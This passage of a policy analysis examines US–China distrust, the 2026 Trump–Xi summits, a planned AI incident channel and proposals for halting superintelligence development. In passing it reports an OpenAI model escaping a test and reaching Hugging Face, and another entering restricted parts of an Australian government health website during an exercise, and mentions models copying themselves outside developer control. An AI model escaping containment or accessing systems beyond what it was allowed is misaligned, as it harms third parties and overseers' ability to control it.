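The people proposing restraint have added to the suspicion. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), a Global Times article on Chinese experts' reactions, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The Global Times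 chooses experts who support the official line, so the article is better evidence of how Beijing wants the debate understood than of what its leaders privately think. The suspicion is still reasonable, because Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead.

Beijing also has reason to doubt that an American promise would last. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was a party, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. In September 2025, two weeks after trade talks with China in Madrid, Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Both governments suspended their measures after Trump and Xi met that autumn.

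The November rule exposed another disagreement inside the US government. The Commerce Department announced it but made clear that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump said that one member of his administration wanted to be friendly with China, that another wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. A Chinese negotiator would have to guess which of the two would be in charge of a treaty.

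### Why Washington doubts Chinese compliance

American leaders often assume that China would cheat on an agreement, or at least refuse one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said the November rule would close "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

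In one current dispute, American officials have examined whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips, illegally diverted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put it on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it obeys all applicable laws. Another dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Amodei wants the government to crack down on the practice.

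Chip smuggling and distillation are limited evidence about whether China would keep a treaty. China never agreed to the American chip controls, so a company that evades them breaks American law without breaking any commitment China made. Distillation may breach a company's terms of use, but that is different from a state violating an agreement. The smuggling matters more for enforcing a treaty, because Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips are.

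China's record on its own commitments is a better test, and it is mixed.

| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain | Attacks fell at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge |
| Xi's 2015 statement that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands | China later placed missiles there, and calls its installations defensive |
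| 2020 trade deal with the United States | China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | China admits regular international inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Chinese companies broke the ban on CFC-11, and Beijing then tightened enforcement |

The hacking pledge is the most relevant of these to AI, because the activity was secret, valuable and hard to trace. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had dropped sharply, though the decline had begun before the pledge. Beijing denies breaking it. Purchases under the trade deal are easy to count, but the pandemic disrupted trade in both years. In the two clearest successes, outsiders could check compliance, either through inspectors or through air measurements that foreign scientists could make themselves.

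In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to hack into about 30 organisations. China rejected the accusation. American officials who believe such reports will worry that Chinese inspectors would steal whatever they saw.

Some of the distrust rests on broader judgements about the Chinese government. In an online debate among people worried about AI, one participant compared Xi's China to Russia and expected its armed forces to keep working on AI in secret even if the government enforced a treaty on civilian companies. Another called this view a caricature and saw no evidence that Beijing would pursue AI supremacy if that meant national suicide. Neither had evidence about what China's leaders would do if they believed superintelligence would kill them.

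### Equal limits, chip sales and the gain from a frozen race

Advocates answer the charge of containment by pointing out that a halt would bind both countries. The South China Morning Post article argues that after a deal, governments could control compute on equal terms and drop the restrictions that Washington now imposes alone. It also argues that China should be included in the international network of AI safety institutes, which had left it out. A participant in the online debate thought that if the United States was verifiably stopping too, it should not be hard to persuade Beijing that a slowdown was not an attempt to suppress China.

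The same rules would affect the two countries differently because they would start from different positions. At present, China sees American companies adding chips every month while Washington restricts China's purchases of them. But if those companies had to shut down their largest training runs while Chinese inspectors watched, Ma's accusation that they want only others to slow down would be hard to sustain.

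Washington could also relax its chip controls in exchange for Chinese compliance. The red-team study suggests offering advanced chips with built-in mechanisms to restrict their use, but Beijing may not want them. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed fitting exported chips with location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Ordinary chips in monitored data centres might be more acceptable to China but less acceptable to Washington.

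The offer would probably be worth most if Washington made it early. The researcher expects China to be more cooperative while it depends on foreign hardware and more tempted to leave a treaty as its own chips improve. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that Chinese analysts expect stricter American rules to reduce China's access to the best computing power, but think customers' demand for cheap AI could speed up the move to domestic chips. Washington will have less to offer as that move progresses. Congress could also take the decision away from the president by passing a law on chip exports, which Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, expects to draw support from both parties.

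Another reply is that China would benefit from a halt because it is behind. It would no longer have to fear that the United States would reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate China. Tao cites a CNBC report that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. If China expects to fall further behind, a halt would keep its position from getting worse.

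Chinese leaders would have to believe that forecast, but their newspapers report the opposite. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap at just 2.7 percent. A government that expects to catch up soon gains much less from a freeze. The complaints from Tencent and MiniMax suggest that Chinese developers are less confident, though companies short of chips also have a reason to exaggerate the shortage to get more state support.

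China could also exploit a US leader's fear of superintelligence. In one scenario from the online debate, Washington believes that superintelligence would be fatal, while China's experts call the idea crazy. Beijing could then demand concessions, perhaps over Taiwan, sign the treaty and secretly continue its own programme. Washington might not dare to restart its programme in response. Equal limits and chip sales would not prevent this, because the problem would be a difference in belief. Inspectors would have to detect the secret project.

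The participant who described this scenario thought that Beijing would listen mainly to Chinese experts, and that none of them was warning about AI risk as forcefully as Western advocates were. This was in the early years of the debate, before Yao and Zhang signed the call for a prohibition. Their support gives the argument Chinese backing that American companies can't provide, but in December 2026 Gao's view was still much closer to government policy than theirs was.

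## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed that their governments would hold regular talks on AI's risks and warn each other of serious incidents. Neither leader offered to limit how capable AI may become or how much compute a company may use for training.

The two governments published separate accounts of these meetings, and some of the agreements appear in only one of them.

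| Meeting | Both governments announced | Only one side reported | Refused or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A relationship of "strategic stability" | Its own idea of what that meant | Chip controls |
| Washington, 24–26 September | An AI dialogue, an incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications | White House: a shared name for AI. China: Trump's call for closer cooperation on AI | Trump opposed new guardrails, and nobody defined an incident |
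| Shenzhen, 19 November | A general interest in managing AI's risks | United States: "minimum guardrails" and a human role in major military decisions | Trump opposed global rules, and the chip dispute continued |
| Miami, mid-December | Still to come | – | – |

### The Beijing summit in May

Trump's trip to Beijing was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Beijing used much the same phrase. Liu (2026) compared the two accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that Washington was describing a set of practical deals, while Beijing meant a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

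The ambiguity let both leaders declare success, and it did little harm because the phrase committed them to nothing specific. It would be dangerous in a halt treaty, because if the two governments understood a ban on research differently, one might treat work the other considered permitted as cheating.

The summit produced new channels for discussing AI but no agreed terms. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists thought the promise of these channels was uncertain. But a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

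The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

Reuters reported plans for a new dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did in November.

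### The state visit to Washington in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took part in the preparatory talks, had often said that the United States must win the AI race. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported this view in June. In early September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). About a week later he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

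A government can try to win the AI race and still want a warning if its rival loses control of a model. On the weekend before the summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

On 24 September, hours before he met Xi, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). He added that the only guardrail the United States had in mind was the Justice Department: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Xi said in public that day that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, and noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed Silicon Valley's warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

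They then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. According to China's foreign ministry, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue, exchanging views on risks and benefits, and jointly preventing misuse. He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which fits Beijing's complaints about chip controls. The ministry reported that Trump called for stronger cooperation because AI concerns the future of humanity, a much warmer message than his post. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so China's account is the only source for these remarks.

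The formal results came out over the following two days. The White House published the American list in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the list's wording alongside that of China's State Council.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
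| Purpose | Exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. The two texts otherwise match closely, so this is the firmest agreement on AI that the leaders reached all year. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the two governments have not opened talks specifically about the technology that a halt treaty would ban.

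American officials quickly played down the results. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

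### How the incident channel might work

The channel is meant to keep an accident from turning into a confrontation. If the OpenAI model that escaped its test in July had hacked a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese engineers would have seen an attack from American servers. A quick warning from Washington could have helped them contain the damage and given Beijing a reason not to retaliate.

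For that to happen, OpenAI would have to notice the escape and tell the US government. Officials would have to decide, probably within hours and with incomplete information, whether to admit it to China. Beijing would have to believe them. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway model, so Beijing might ask for technical records that Washington would prefer to keep secret.

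Neither government has published rules for the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what a notification would contain. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still had not announced who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

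The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the site had been Chinese, Washington might have considered the episode too minor to report, while Beijing saw it as an intrusion into a government system. A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal more about each country's models. A government might stay silent under a high threshold, even if its rival was already treating the event as an attack.

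Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so either country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The Cold War example supports him. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree until 1971 on some of the events that required a message. That year, each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to give notice before launching missiles beyond its own territory towards the other country. An AI version could list similar triggers, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control or attacking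 critical infrastructure abroad.

An AI safety channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two countries already had a military telephone link, but no rule obliged him to answer. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. If that work produced a duty to respond, the two governments could extend it to AI incidents.

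### Bessent's speech and the exchange on testing

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he aimed to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

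EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention testing or checks before release. The exchange on testing is therefore an American expectation and not yet a joint commitment. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue's November session.

An exchange would raise practical problems even if both sides wanted it. Developers test whether a model can help make biological weapons, break into computers or deceive the people supervising it. A detailed test for any of these abilities could be dangerous, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. Sharing results would also show a rival what the best models can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

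Shared tests would be more useful for some halt plans than for others. Plan A depends on a capability ceiling that Washington and Beijing raise together, so they would need a common way to tell when a model had reached it. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's cap would mostly count operations, so they would have less use for tests of what a model can do.

Bessent did not suggest slowing AI development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the planned exchanges as carrying no commitment to do so. A country can test a model before release and still train a more powerful one the following month.

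### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

This was a change of tone for Trump, who in September had wanted to leave AI alone. The agreement was weak because it did not define "guardrail", which could mean anything from a company's own safety test to a cap on training. China's foreign ministry reported that both leaders favoured cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

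The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached a more specific understanding, to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his broader version of the agreement, humans would take part in any military decision that AI makes; in the narrower one, no major military operation would begin without a human being involved.

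Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because the crew might have only seconds to react. The broader version would seem to forbid this, but the narrower one would probably allow it. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approved hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice would technically be involved in every strike. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

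President Biden and Xi set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that statement. Bessent's version would cover far more military activity, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from him.

The understanding would also be hard to verify. Inspectors could not tell from a data centre's power use whether a general had really weighed an order to attack. The understanding might still reduce the risk of accidental war, because each government has its own reasons for not letting a machine start one. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview called for American companies to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both countries could follow the military rule strictly and still build superintelligence.

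### Trump's opposition to global rules and Xi's calls for control

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the leaders' statements in Shenzhen as contrasting approaches to governing AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Their language differed, but it is easy to exaggerate how far their policies differ.

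Trump objects both to global institutions and to limits on development. The first objection would be easier to satisfy. Plan A leaves regulation to each country, so an American president could present it as a deal between two sovereign governments. MIRI's agreement would have an international staff approve training runs, so it would be harder to defend against the charge that it is a "globalist scheme of control", to use Kratsios's phrase. But both plans would stop American companies from racing ahead, and Trump has shown no willingness to accept that.

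Xi's words are closer to the advocates'. The advocates argue that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, so a leader who insists that AI must always stay under human control would have to forbid building one until somebody does. Xi has asked only for coordination and shared rules, not for a ban.

Xi also risks little by calling for cooperation while Trump rejects binding rules. He can appear responsible without deciding whether to admit American inspectors or freeze China's chipmaking. Stalin's government similarly proposed a ban on the atomic bomb in 1946 while racing to build its own. Xi may be more sincere than Stalin was, but nobody can tell from his speeches. Only an American offer to halt superintelligence development would show whether he was willing to halt it too.

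Trump was partly right when he claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it is. Neither he nor Xi has offered to limit AI capability or training, which is the central demand of a halt treaty. But Xi wants more talks and more shared standards than Trump does.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

Other countries and institutions were asking for more. On 23 September, the day before the Oval Office meeting, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The council could not impose a halt on the United States or China, because both are permanent members and can veto its resolutions.

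On 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Trump had said he would reject such a framework. Xi favours a role for the UN but has not offered to accept independent inspectors.

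Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Both have agreed to exchange alerts with each other, so they probably stayed out because they prefer to deal with each other directly on AI, not because they object to alerts.

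### How analysts judged the results

Most analysts thought the September summit was useful but modest. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Other analysts in the article thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but small steps could lead to closer diplomatic ties. Analysts consulted by CBS News saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

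Events since then mostly support Kreps. In the eight weeks between the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, the two governments added subjects to their talks, from testing to military decisions, but made no binding commitments on them. The United States also tightened its chip controls.

The Cold War gives the hopeful view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating over tests for years, and they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Better communication can help governments agree on a limit they already want, but it is much less likely to make them want one.

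### The distance from MIRI's staged path

The appendix to MIRI's draft describes stages in which the two governments would build trust before accepting limits, and their progress so far has been uneven.

| Step in MIRI's path | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration by the two leaders | Separate statements by each government |
| Promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None |
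| Each country tracks its own chips, and research on verification begins | No joint commitment |
| Secure channels between senior officials | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, with few published details |
| Confidential yearly reports on leading AI systems | None, though Bessent expects an exchange on testing |
| Notice before major training runs | None |
| Negotiations on limits to training, chips and research | None |

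The governments have begun part of the second stage without completing the first. The lack of a cyberattack promise matters because each country already accuses the other of hacking. Bessent complained about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks the day after the Shenzhen meeting. A promise on cyberattacks would restrain behaviour that both governments may find useful, whereas an incident channel only involves reporting accidents.

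The channel differs from MIRI's notices of training runs in the same way. After an accident, a government may want its rival to know what happened, but announcing a training run in advance would reveal plans that might help the rival compete. Two governments could therefore want the channel even if both intended to keep racing, so their agreement to create it is weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

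The agreement may still make later steps easier. To define an AI incident, officials will need shared terms and some knowledge of each other's systems. If the channel worked in a real emergency, each government would also have seen the other tell the truth when it was embarrassing. But the first step toward accepting a halt treaty is agreeing to negotiate one, and an exchange of views on risks and benefits falls short of that.

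### The meeting expected in Miami

The two leaders are expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington was cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the summit largely as a setting for their meeting. AsiaOne expects them to focus on trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of a tariff truce that ends in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting from "a very realistic point of view".

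A G20 agreement to limit AI is very unlikely because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology. Trump and Xi could still add to their own arrangements by publishing the incident channel's thresholds, naming the officials responsible for it or issuing a joint text on military decisions. None of these steps would require either country to slow its AI development.

A promise to give notice of the largest training runs would be more significant. Each government would have to tell the other something about its plans, and intelligence agencies could compare the notices with what they saw at known data centres, although the promise would not limit the runs themselves. It would also be the first commitment either country has made to the other about how companies develop AI, rather than how governments respond when it goes wrong.
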